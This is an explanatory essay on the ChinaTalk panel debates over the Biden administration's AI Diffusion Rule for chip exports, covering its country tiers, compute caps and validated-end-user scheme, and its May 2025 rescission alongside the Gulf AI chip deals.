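# ChinaTalk's debates over the Biden AI Diffusion Rule and its rescission

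## What the Diffusion Rule would have done, and who debated it on ChinaTalk

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, was a US regulation on exports of advanced AI chips and the most capable AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, released it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, and a country's tier largely determined how many chips its companies could buy and on what terms. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text, appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Companies never had to comply, because in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials not to apply it,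 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

The Biden administration wanted to keep the AI industry from moving abroad and to protect national security. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet released with the rule, warned against offshoring AI and said the world's AI should run "on American rails". BIS argued that advanced models could help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance, but that the same models could bring considerable economic and social benefits if held by vetted companies working under secure conditions. The rule therefore combined limits with faster access for vetted companies.

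### ChinaTalk and its guests

Jordan Schneider runs ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China, technology and American policy, and favours strict chip controls. *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024) explains the reasoning. It argues that the US is in strategic competition with China and that chips and AI will shape the century. Of AI's three ingredients (data, algorithms and hardware), it argues that hardware offers liberal democracies the best chance of a lasting lead, and that only aggressive government intervention can preserve that lead.

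That episode came out on 3 December 2024, the day after the Commerce Department issued new controls on advanced memory chips and chipmaking equipment. Schneider thought the October 2022 controls were excellent and the October 2023 update repaired them well, but he gave the new ones a C+ at best. He thought they came too late, after Chinese companies had stockpiled, and conceded too much to industry. He also disliked their complexity, and would have preferred simpler rules that Washington imposed on its allies' companies and backed with billion-dollar fines. One guest, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the package undeniably stronger than the 2023 update but said it had major gaps. The other, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, listed specific gaps, including the Chinese memory maker CXMT, which the Commerce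 Department had left off its trade blacklist.

ChinaTalk's criticism that Biden was doing too little didn't mean it would like the Diffusion Rule. The rule reached much further than anything before it, but it was also a strong example of the complexity that Schneider had just complained about. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) called the rule's controls and exceptions arguably the most complex that BIS had ever written.

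Schneider convened a panel on the rule in January 2025 and published the transcript as ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*. Patel returned, joined by Lennart Heim of RAND, a policy research organisation; Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant for RAND and a fellow at CSIS and at the University of California, San Diego; and Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry. No chip seller or opponent of the rule from government took part, and the panel discussed the industry's complaints only at second hand. Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025) reported that America's top chipmaker had called the rule "sweeping overreach".

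Heim explained the provisions to the others using round numbers, which are close to those in the published text. In a few places, the text is more generous or narrower than the discussion suggested, and those differences matter for judging the arguments that followed.

### The controls it extended

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced AI chips, mainly to China. The October 2023 update required licences for exports to more countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, and also covered Chinese companies abroad. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* traces the coverage of those companies to an end-user control that BIS introduced in November 2023 and that the Diffusion Rule later incorporated into its worldwide requirement.

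The two remaining problems were diversion, which means moving lawfully sold chips to a country or company barred from having them, and remote access, which means using chips in another country over a network, usually by renting them from a cloud provider. Patel told the ChinaTalk panel that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it served ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

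The Diffusion Rule required a licence worldwide for the most powerful data-centre chips, which Goodrich described as roughly Nvidia's A100 and anything better. The new requirement did not cover gaming chips, ordinary processors or the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell even to China.

### The three tiers

The rule required licences worldwide but also exempted many buyers, so it was less harsh than the requirement alone suggests. The operative text, archived online as BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), treats the three groups of countries as follows.

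- Tier one is the US and 18 partners: Canada; the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium and the Netherlands; the Nordic countries Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland; and, in Asia and the Pacific, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A company with both its premises and its headquarters in tier one could buy chips without a licence after signing a certificate about how it would use them.
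- Tier two is most of the world, or about 120 countries by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Companies there could buy chips, within limits.
- Tier three is Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS would presume to refuse any licence, and the same presumption followed a tier-three company wherever it set up a subsidiary.

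Heim described tier one as mostly NATO allies, the Five Eyes intelligence partners and Ireland. That description gives too little weight to the Asian members and obscures the fact that Poland, Portugal and several other NATO members were in tier two, alongside India, Israel, Singapore and the Gulf states.

### Getting chips into a tier-two country

BIS measured computing power in "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. TPP figures are hard to picture, so the panel converted them into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total TPP. One H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

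The rule made an exception for small purchases. Heim put the threshold at about 1,700 H100 equivalents, which matches the 26,900,000 TPP in BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*. This was a yearly allowance for each buyer across all sellers and shipments. BIS would have counted it by ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not get a larger allowance by creating subsidiaries. Buyers did not have to apply to BIS for approval. They certified that they were under the limit, and the seller sent BIS a copy of the certification. Sellers also had to notify BIS before shipments of about 200 H100 equivalents.

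A seller needed an ordinary licence for exports above that allowance, and the country cap applied to those licences. Heim's figure of roughly 50,000 H100s again matches the BIS text, which sets 790,000,000 TPP per country. The cap was a single total for 2025 through 2027, counting only chips licensed to a country since the start of 2025. BIS's policy was to deny licences beyond the cap, so a country that used up its share in 2025 would have had to wait for BIS to set new allocations. For comparison, Heim mentioned that Elon Musk had recently announced a single cluster of 100,000 H100s, about twice what an ordinary tier-two country could license in three years.

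A government that gave Washington suitable assurances could have had its cap raised by up to 100%, to about 100,000 H100 equivalents. Purchases under the small-buyer exception also appear to fall outside the cap, since BIS would have counted only licensed chips.

The rule is less clear about whose licences would have used up the cap. Heim said the cap applied to everyone, so if Amazon's cloud business used some of it first, less would remain for others. The text caps exports "to or within" a tier-two country, but it also gives a presumption of approval to exports to any company headquartered in tier one. I read that as an ambiguity BIS would have had to settle in practice.

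### Validated end users

Anyone with bigger plans would have applied to become a validated end user ("verified" in the ChinaTalk transcript), a data-centre operator that BIS approves in advance to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS had opened this scheme to data centres in autumn 2024, and the Diffusion Rule split it in two.

Universal status was for companies with headquarters in tier one. One approval would have let Microsoft, for example, build anywhere outside tier three, with no fixed cap on the number of chips but with limits on where it kept its total AI computing power. BIS's *Part 748*, the part of the export regulations containing the scheme, allows at most 25% of that total outside tier one and at most 7% in any one country outside tier one. An American company must also keep at least half of its total in the US.

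An American hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google) with 1,000,000 H100 equivalents would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the US and at least 750,000 in tier one, including the US. It could have placed at most 250,000 (25%) in tier two and at most 70,000 (7%) in any single tier-two country, so it would have needed four such countries to reach the 250,000 limit. Because the limits were shares of the company's total, they would have risen as the company grew. To put 100,000 in the UAE, it would have needed about 1.43 million in total. A French company of the same size would have faced the 25% and 7% limits but not the requirement to keep half its total in the US.

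National status was the route for companies from tier two, though tier-one companies could also apply. Each authorisation covered one country, so an Emirati AI company such as G42 would have needed one for the UAE and another for Kenya. Its government would also have needed an arrangement with Washington. In return, the company would have received its own allowance, separate from the country cap. That allowance was set to rise from about 40,000 H100 equivalents in early 2025 to about 100,000 by the end of that year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027.

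The cap of 50,000 applied only to buyers without validated status. A single approved national operator could eventually have held more than six times that number, and far more in its home country than the 70,000 open to the American company in the example. The rule's effect therefore depended on how readily BIS would grant the status, and the rule was rescinded before that was tested.

### Accounting for chips and guarding them

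Both kinds of validated end user would have had to give BIS a full count of the chips at each facility twice a year and open their records to review, including on site. Heim also described checking a chip's location by "pinging" it, or timing how long a signal takes to travel between it and computers in known places. BIS mentioned ping times only as an example of how applicants for national status might show that their chips had not left the country. The rule did not require chipmakers to build location checks into their products.

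The security duties were stricter. An operator had to meet the standards behind FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest certification for unclassified cloud services, and have an accredited outside assessor confirm this every year. It had to keep windows out of the server rooms and either run guard patrols around the clock or install an intrusion alarm with a fifteen-minute response. It also had to screen staff for ties to tier-three governments and militaries, and show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. This last duty would have forced some operators to choose between suppliers. Most of the physical, computer and personnel security duties had a later deadline of 15 January 2026.

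### Model weights and rented computing

The last part of the rule concerned model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run it. Heim told the panel that a thief who has the weights no longer needs the chips that produced them. The rule therefore required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Heim estimated that training at this scale cost more than $100 million in computing alone. According to Perkins Coie, the threshold was about double the computing used to train the most advanced models of the day, so the licence requirement would not have applied to any existing model.

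Companies from tier one could have moved such weights between their own secure data centres, including those in tier two. BIS would by default have refused requests from companies from anywhere else. Models with openly published weights were exempt. A closed model was also exempt if its training took less computing than it would take to match the best open model. As open models improved, the threshold would have risen and the control would have applied to fewer closed models.

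Heim told the panel that the rule did not deal with remote access. He was right about most uses, but not about training the largest models. Under the BIS text, validated end users and tier-one buyers using the licence exemption needed BIS permission to rent out chips to a company from outside tier one for training a model above the threshold. Renting chips to run finished models and selling access to a model over the internet remained lawful. A Chinese company could therefore have kept renting computing power in Malaysia for a great deal of AI work, including training any model below the threshold.

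## The January 2025 debate over licensing AI chips worldwide

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

The ChinaTalk panel began with evidence that Chinese companies were getting around the earlier controls. Patel cited the growth of data centres in Malaysia and said that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. Goodrich pointed to the Malaysian company YTL Power, which had announced two big projects on neighbouring sites, one with Nvidia and the other with GDS, a Chinese data-centre operator. He called this a red flag, though it doesn't show that any chips were transferred.

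Goodrich also described reports of a data centre set up only to fool an inspector, whose owners packed everything up and shipped it out after Nvidia's staff had visited once and seen the chips in place. When Miller asked what share of the chips going to tier-two countries ended up in the wrong hands, Goodrich said no one really knew, because only the suppliers of chips and servers had the numbers. Sales to Southeast Asia had spiked in 2023 and 2024, but the region was also building data centres for its own use. The panel had reasonable evidence that chips were being diverted, but very little evidence of how many.

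Goodrich saw that ignorance as a reason for the rule. BIS had little capacity for enforcement, and he said that looking for diverted chips without a record of where chips were supposed to be was like looking for a needle in a haystack. In October 2023 BIS had asked the industry for other ways to stop diversion, such as controls built into the chips, and got a lukewarm response. Without such alternatives, he thought, BIS could find out where the chips were only through a scheme like this one.

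Remote access is harder to fit into this case, and Heim seemed to contradict himself about it. He told the panel that the rule didn't cover remote access, but then said validated end users would have to check that their customers weren't diverting computing power, which he counted as an advantage of the rule. On 15 January, he said on a Lawfare podcast, *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025), that the rule governed remote use "only a tiny bit".

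That last version is the most accurate, since the rule restricted rentals only for training very large models. This small restriction still mattered because no other US export control covered rentals. *From Chips to AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, described the framework as limiting rented computing as well as the physical supply of chips. After the May 2025 withdrawal, a writer in the National Law Review concluded that formal repeal would leave no US export control on renting out computing power, a gap that BIS had acknowledged in 2023. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had already recommended that the government keep this part of the rule (CNAS 2025). Oversight of cloud customers was still a "glaring gap" in June 2026, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) in Issues in Science and Technology.

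In Malaysia, the rule would have worked mostly by limiting who could own chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If servers and cooling double that, the roughly 50,000 chips allowed under the country cap would have used about 70 megawatts, a small fraction of the three gigawatts that Malaysia was adding. Not all of that capacity was for AI chips, and small purchases fell outside the cap. But anyone building a large AI data centre there would soon have needed validated status, and BIS could have asked who the customers were before granting it.

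### One approval in place of many

Heim argued that a rule covering the whole world could still require fewer licences. Universal status, for example, would have replaced Microsoft's licences for each shipment to the UAE with a single approval. Allen made a similar point about small buyers in CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a podcast recorded the day the rule came out. Governments had complained to Washington about long waits for licences to buy as few as a dozen chips, and the exception for small purchases would have dealt with those delays. Heim also preferred published conditions to the private bargaining over Microsoft's deal with G42.

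The rule reduced paperwork only where sellers already needed licences, as in the Gulf and Vietnam. It added paperwork for sales to countries such as Malaysia and Poland, which had not required licences before.

Goodrich supported the rule but wondered whether the Commerce Department could run something this large. Heim answered that the designers knew BIS was short of money, and had exempted small shipments so that staff could look closely at big data centres. Janet Egan of CNAS was still doubtful. In the discussion with Frazier and colleagues, she said that BIS was reportedly underfunded and already struggling to keep up, and that widening its job so much made no sense without more resources or new technology. Her doubt seems well founded. BIS would have processed fewer individual licences, but vetting and monitoring validated end users would have been a large new job. By 15 January BIS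 had published a table for tracking each country's allocation, which was easier than that vetting and monitoring.

Miller asked whether BIS would release older chips from control as chips improved, or keep the limits frozen. Heim said that any fixed threshold would eventually catch more products, because chips were getting faster and more of them were becoming AI chips. Even a high-end Apple processor might cross it one day. He thought officials would have to keep reassessing the threshold, raising it if AI proved harmless over the next three years and perhaps tightening controls if progress sped up. He called this a fundamental challenge for the framework and offered no mechanism for it.

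The country caps would also have become outdated. BIS set them in total computing power, so a chip twice as fast would have used up twice as much of the allowance. A country would have got the same amount of computing, but that amount would have shrunk relative to the newest clusters. BIS declined to set allocations for later years, citing changes in security needs, geopolitics and the industry.

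### Where data centres would go, and who would pay

Goodrich's other main argument was that the US could lose data centres to foreign incentives, as he feared a repeat of what had happened with chip manufacturing. Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and China had offered billions of dollars in incentives for chip factories, and the US share of chip manufacturing fell from nearly 40% in 1990 to less than 20%. Saudi Arabia and the UAE now had over a trillion dollars between them, and technology executives were lining up to visit. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, also expected data centres to drift towards places that offered cheap power and financial incentives but might not share American priorities.

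Schneider added that limits abroad would help only if companies could build at home, where electricity was the bottleneck. The day after BIS released the rule, Biden signed an order on building AI infrastructure in the US, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025).

Heim assumed that officials had chosen shares the hyperscalers already met, so that the rule would preserve the existing pattern without forcing anyone to move. Goodrich thought tier two had plenty of room. The newest American supercomputer for modelling nuclear weapons, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 44,000 GPUs (the type of chip used for most AI work), and an ordinary tier-two country could license slightly more than that. This comparison makes the rule look a bit more generous than it was, because the country cap had to serve every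 unvalidated buyer for three years and commercial AI clusters were already larger than the Livermore machine.

Patel told the ChinaTalk panel that Nvidia would lose some sales, because Western countries were short of data-centre space for the chips refused to Malaysia and Chinese demand had been helping to drive the market. Allen argued in the CSIS podcast that Nvidia would sell the same chips to different buyers. He said it was sold out, with more than one customer waiting for every chip its manufacturer could produce, and hadn't told investors to expect lower revenue. Allen was probably right about the first few months, while supply was the limit. Patel's argument matters more over several years, when supply can grow and the number of places to put chips becomes important.

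Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia earned more abroad than in the US and got 17% of its revenue from China. The Chinese share is a poor measure of the rule's cost, because earlier controls already governed those sales. Goodrich suggested watching what companies told shareholders, since some had publicly predicted catastrophe before and then reported no effect.

Nvidia published its objections on 13 January. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret, and accused the administration of trying to rig markets. He argued that the rule would do nothing for American security and would weaken the competition that had put the US ahead. He gave no estimate of lost sales. He also complained that the rule controlled technology already found in gaming PCs. This was misleading at best, because the new worldwide licence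 requirement applied to data-centre chips.

Oracle's objections were more detailed. Oracle executive vice president Glueck (2025) set them out in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* on 5 January, working from a draft of the rule. He accepted controls on using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and on training frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence. But he argued that most GPUs were ordinary parts of cloud services that did things like detect bank fraud or recommend products, and that most data centres had far too few GPUs to threaten anyone. He wanted BIS to concentrate on the few enormous sites that could train frontier models, which use too much power to be hidden.

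Glueck's best objections concerned the security standards and the gaps in the draft. FedRAMP High was designed for US government data, and most commercial data centres abroad didn't meet it and had no reason to apart from the rule. Meeting it would have changed the economics of building them. He also asked how the rule would treat a bank that kept cloud equipment in its own building, and whether replacing old chips would count against a country's cap.

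Other parts of Glueck's case were weaker. He dismissed fears of diversion as unfounded because American cloud companies watched their chips closely. That may be a fair defence of Oracle's own buildings, but it doesn't address the reports of smuggling by others or the worry about renting, and Patel had named Oracle as one of ByteDance's suppliers. Glueck also described the small-purchase exception as an almost worthless national limit shared by all sellers, whereas the published text gave each buyer its own yearly allowance. He claimed that the rule would shrink the global chip market for US companies by 80%, but he cited a newspaper article and showed no calculation.

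Schneider found it odd that Google, Amazon and Microsoft weren't supporting a rule that could remove many of their competitors. Under the rule, Brunei might have to rent AI computing from Amazon instead of building its own data centre with Nvidia's help. Patel agreed that companies with universal status would "benefit massively". Goodrich replied that no industry welcomes a new regulator, and compared the reaction to carmakers' early opposition to seat belts. Microsoft came close to neutral, though. Allen quoted its president, Brad Smith, as confident that it could comply. Glueck rejected the idea that hyperscalers needed protection.

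Small companies had more to worry about. Goodrich expected G42 to manage the application for national status but doubted that a Nepalese cloud supplier would, and asked whether such a company should have been building an AI data centre at all, which is a harsh answer to a company with real customers. Heim was more willing to acknowledge the drawback, and told Frazier and colleagues that new entrants and smaller providers would find the security requirements harder to meet. He also thought companies were complaining so much because a new administration was about to arrive and might change the rule.

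### "Small yard, high fence"

The Biden administration had described its China policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies with military uses and little interference with other trade. Schneider told the ChinaTalk panel that the Diffusion Rule contradicted this. He argued that limits on AI chips matter much only if AI becomes very important, and in that case they restrict economic growth as well as weapons. American officials could hardly keep telling Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, that the controls were only about things like missiles.

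Miller asked whether continued access to AI models over the internet answered this objection. Schneider thought it might just give Washington an off switch. Heim more or less agreed, comparing the arrangement to the international banking system, which countries can use freely until someone cuts them off. He also said that no control could neatly separate the dangerous uses of such a general technology from the profitable ones. His point explains why officials might abandon the small yard, but doesn't show that they had kept to it. Egan, who was fairly sympathetic to the rule, also saw it as a big departure from the old approach.

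Glueck objected from the industry's side that earlier controls had named countries of concern, while this one required licences everywhere, even for countries such as Portugal that neither of the threat assessments cited in the draft had identified as a danger. In the discussion with Frazier and colleagues, Heim replied to this kind of complaint that most countries had never planned a cluster of 100,000 chips and would notice little difference. Egan answered that perception mattered too. Governments were hearing in public that Washington would decide how AI developed, and the European Commission had objected to a rule that split the EU's single market. Heim conceded that tier one was too rigid and that the rule should have told countries how to join.

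*Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, described how the validated-end-user scheme also used access to American chips to pressure cloud providers into limiting Chinese equipment. Supporters saw that as a benefit. Allen called the offer a diplomatic carrot and said the UAE had already accepted a similar bargain because it valued American technology more.

Goodrich thought a country would lose very little by renting computing power. Thailand, he said, would get more from spending $5 billion on the use of AI in banks, hospitals and transport than from spending it on its own data centres. Schneider suggested that companies that only rented might never learn the skills needed to train models efficiently. He cited the writer Kevin Xu's theory that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had those skills partly because it came out of a hedge fund that had run its own servers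 for 15 years. Heim accepted that there was a downside and said the rule reflected a judgement that national security justified it.

The rule left more room for such companies than this exchange suggests. Egan mentioned that DeepSeek had reportedly trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Each tier-two buyer could have bought about 1,700 H100 equivalents a year without a licence, so a small laboratory could have assembled a similar cluster in two years. That would still have been a modest start compared with DeepSeek, which reportedly also had 20,000 older A100 chips, according to Heim in an earlier ChinaTalk episode, *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. Schneider's point is therefore strongest for companies that want to experiment at a larger scale, which would have needed a licence or validated status.

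### Whether China could fill the gap

The industry's most serious warning was that countries unable to buy enough American chips would buy Chinese ones. In December, Glueck (2024) had predicted in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* that the draft rule would hand China most of the world's advanced AI deployments. If that was right, the US would have lost customers and influence, and sales to those customers would have funded the growth of its main competitor.

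Goodrich agreed that this would be a bad outcome but told the ChinaTalk panel that China couldn't do it yet. Chinese companies sold phones, surveillance systems and ordinary cloud services throughout the developing world, but AI chips were much harder to make. China had one or perhaps two factories producing advanced chips at around 7 nanometres, two or three generations behind the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. It was years behind in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Its factories were struggling to fill domestic orders from Baidu and Tencent. To supply the world, they would have had to make millions of processors, with enough memory and packaging for all of them.

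Software was another barrier. Most developers wrote for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving to MindSpore, the equivalent from China's Huawei, meant reworking much of their code. Goodrich doubted that a Thai company would have the staff to do this. He added that nobody had found a data centre outside China with at least 10,000 to 20,000 H100 equivalents that ran entirely on Chinese chips.

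Heim had looked for evidence of use in the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models. It listed hardware for about 260 of roughly 700 systems, and he found only two trained on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. He gave Frazier and colleagues slightly different totals, about 250 of 800, but again found two Ascend models. He also said that a colleague had searched worldwide for data centres using Chinese chips and hadn't found many, and that Huawei's best chip was at least four years behind Nvidia's.

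Heim's count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nearly two-thirds of the systems had no hardware data and because it covered training, while many national projects wanted to run models. More basically, Heim was measuring what people chose when most of the world could buy Nvidia's chips freely, and the rule would have changed that. Epoch AI later wrote that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips when they could get them, because Chinese software was unreliable and poorly documented, but that they might accept the extra cost of Chinese chips when they couldn't. Goodrich's argument about production holds up better, because countries can't buy chips that Huawei hasn't made, however much they want them.

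Egan didn't expect another country to build a rival supply chain just because it resented depending on the US, since making advanced AI chips takes so much money and specialised knowledge at so many separate stages. Western governments had complained for eight or nine years about depending on China for critical minerals and had done little to change it. But she was talking mainly about new suppliers, and China was already investing heavily. In *America Last?*, published that February, Glueck (2025) argued that Beijing would commit whatever resources it took to gain the lead.

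The panel also noticed that the rule did not control Nvidia's H20 chip, which was less useful for training models but good for inference, or running finished ones. Goodrich expected developing countries that disliked the licensing process to buy H20s and so stay on American technology. This is a good answer to the claim that they would have to turn to Huawei, at least for countries that mainly wanted to run models.

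But China could buy the H20 too, and the chip was becoming more valuable. Newer models were getting better results by working longer on each question, so inference was taking up more computing power. Goodrich suggested that Beijing could exploit this by having Chinese companies use H20s at home and send a few Huawei chips to prominent foreign projects, as apparent proof that the rule was failing. Heim wanted to extend controls to the H20, but if BIS had applied them worldwide, tier two would have lost the alternative Goodrich was counting on.

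Both men tied their support to conditions that could change. Heim said the rule would most likely fail if officials assumed that China's weakness would last, and he wanted them to keep checking for exports and adjust the limits. Some of his evidence did become outdated, since the Chinese company Z.ai later trained an image model entirely on Ascend chips, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip*. Goodrich said the limits would need serious review if China could produce millions of comparable chips. He thought the rest of the policy would collapse if the separate controls on chipmaking equipment didn't work.

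## The May 2025 withdrawal and the Gulf chip deals

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation by loading companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. BIS promised to issue a regulation formalising the rescission and, at some later date, to replace the rule.

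Companies had made both complaints in January. BIS did not quantify the burden. The diplomatic complaint was better supported, since even Heim had conceded that tier one was too rigid.

BIS issued three pieces of guidance the same day. In the first two, it advised companies on protecting their supply chains against diversion and warned them about letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models. The third, *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), covered Huawei's Ascend chips. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, sell or service an item if they know that someone has broken, or is about to break, US export rules in connection with it. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed its Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D with American software, or had them made on equipment derived from American technology, and that someone involved had probably needed a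 licence. Anyone in any country who used the chips without authorisation therefore risked fines, prison or the loss of export privileges.

This was a presumption, not a ban, because a buyer could still ask the supplier to show that it had the licences. Early accounts made it sound stricter. SemiAnalysis, Patel's research firm, wrote that BIS now deemed any use of Ascend chips anywhere a violation. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS had put out an updated press release by 16 May. The version on the BIS website warns only of "the risks of using" Chinese chips.

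### What the Gulf states were promised

President Trump was touring the Gulf that week. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia agreed to ship 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* also listed a $10 billion partnership between Humain and the chipmaker AMD, and an investment of more than $5 billion by Amazon and Humain in a Saudi "AI zone". On 15 May the Commerce Department announced a framework with the UAE for a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus.

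G42 would build the campus with American partners. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank joined the project's first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, according to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world’s largest set of AI data centres* (2025). The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. The UAE could reportedly import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. In return, the UAE promised about $200 billion of investment.

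The governments published very little about security. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* reported that in June American officials had still not settled the security conditions for the UAE's chips or how to enforce the agreement.

### The case for selling

David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan led the negotiations. Krishnan argued that the partnerships would "lock in the American tech stack" in the region, help American companies expand there, and bring money back for data centres in the US, all under rigorous security guarantees. Sacks said the only question that mattered was whether China wished it had made these deals, and that of course it did. The New York Times reported that officials feared the Emirates would try Chinese technology if Washington kept limiting the country's access to American chips.

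SemiAnalysis made a fuller case in *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), which begins with how data centres are financed. Hyperscalers used to pay for data centres themselves, but the projects planned for 2025 and 2026 were so big that even the richest companies were turning to outside investors. Smaller cloud companies had weaker credit, so a single rise in interest rates could end a project. Gulf investors had cheaper capital than American finance chiefs and were more willing to fund speculative projects.

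Electricity was the other shortage. American grids were reaching their limits as demand rose sharply, and Europe had power shortages and slow permitting. The Gulf had plenty of energy, and SemiAnalysis expected the Middle East to have more than six gigawatts of data centres running by 2030.

Patel and colleagues were more careful than Krishnan about alignment. They thought the deals would pull both states closer to the US if Washington enforced tight security. They also said Huawei didn't have enough capacity to sell Ascend chips outside China, so the US could win these customers before China could compete for them. This is a better argument than the fear of an immediate switch to Huawei, because it doesn't require Huawei to have any chips to sell.

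The economist Tyler Cowen gave the deals hesitant support. He would have preferred the data centres to be on American soil but thought local opposition would stop anyone building them there fast enough. He thought that refusing the Gulf might then let China be the first to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. "If I were president I suppose I would be doing these deals," he wrote, adding that he had very little confidence in anyone's judgement about them, including his own. He wanted to know who would have final control of the data centres and who could shut them down.

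### Mowshowitz's conditions

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered all of them in *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA* (2025), first published on 19 May. ChinaTalk ran a shorter version with Schneider's comments in square brackets. The essay also quotes Schneider's long reply to the SemiAnalysis article. The two agreed on much, but Mowshowitz was more open to the possibility that the deals were sound.

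He wasn't attached to the Diffusion Rule itself and would have accepted any arrangement that kept chips and rented computing power away from China. His main argument was that the big American technology companies could afford to buy every chip Nvidia could make, so Gulf money would mostly change who got the chips. He pointed to how cheaply these companies could borrow, which is some evidence against a shortage of capital, though it is weak evidence about the smaller cloud companies that SemiAnalysis was worried about.

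He took electricity more seriously and called it the one clearly valuable thing the US was getting. But he thought the US could solve the problem itself with natural gas if it changed its permitting rules. Five gigawatts is only about 1% of average American electricity use, but the harder part is usually getting a single site connected quickly.

Mowshowitz also doubted that buying American chips would tie anyone to the rest of American technology. A customer can often switch AI models by changing a few lines of code, and the host government can always cut the power to the building. He was equally sceptical of the investment figures. The UAE had spoken of investing $1.4 trillion in the US over ten years, when by his account its existing direct investment there was $38 billion. (BIS put Emirati direct investment at over $1 trillion in July 2026, a gap far too large to be a year's growth.)

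He concluded that such a deal would be justified only if all of the following were true:

- Security was robust, the US controlled the chips and what they were used for, and it could count on both governments to stay friendly.
- The terms were essentially the best available.
- American companies would have lacked the money or electricity to use most of these chips themselves, or China had spare chips to offer and nowhere to put them.
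- The partnerships were worth more diplomatically than public information suggested.

The list is demanding, and the second condition seems too strict, because governments often make worthwhile agreements without getting the best possible terms. The third condition matters most, and it can at least be checked against how scarce chips and power turned out to be.

### Schneider's objections

Schneider thought Washington had misjudged its bargaining position. The Gulf's alternative to an American deal, he argued, "wasn't Huawei chips, it was no chips". The US was offering about ten times as many chips as Huawei could soon sell there, and BIS could tell buyers that Huawei's Ascend chips were off limits. In a bracketed comment, he mocked officials for citing an old Huawei promise to give Malaysia $75 million worth of chips over two years.

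He was probably right about 2025, since SemiAnalysis agreed that Huawei had no chips to spare. The Huawei guidance also supported his argument, but he treated it as a settled prohibition, when BIS might have been reluctant to punish a state-backed company in a friendly country. His argument is weaker over the years it takes to build a five-gigawatt campus, and Heim had warned against relying on China's weakness.

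Schneider also expected the deals to "cannibalize" data-centre construction in the US and leave the world with three independent centres of AI hardware, two of them outside America's control. Goodrich told Axios much the same, repeating his January warning about foreign subsidies. Patel and colleagues argued that American buyers would gain computing power overall.

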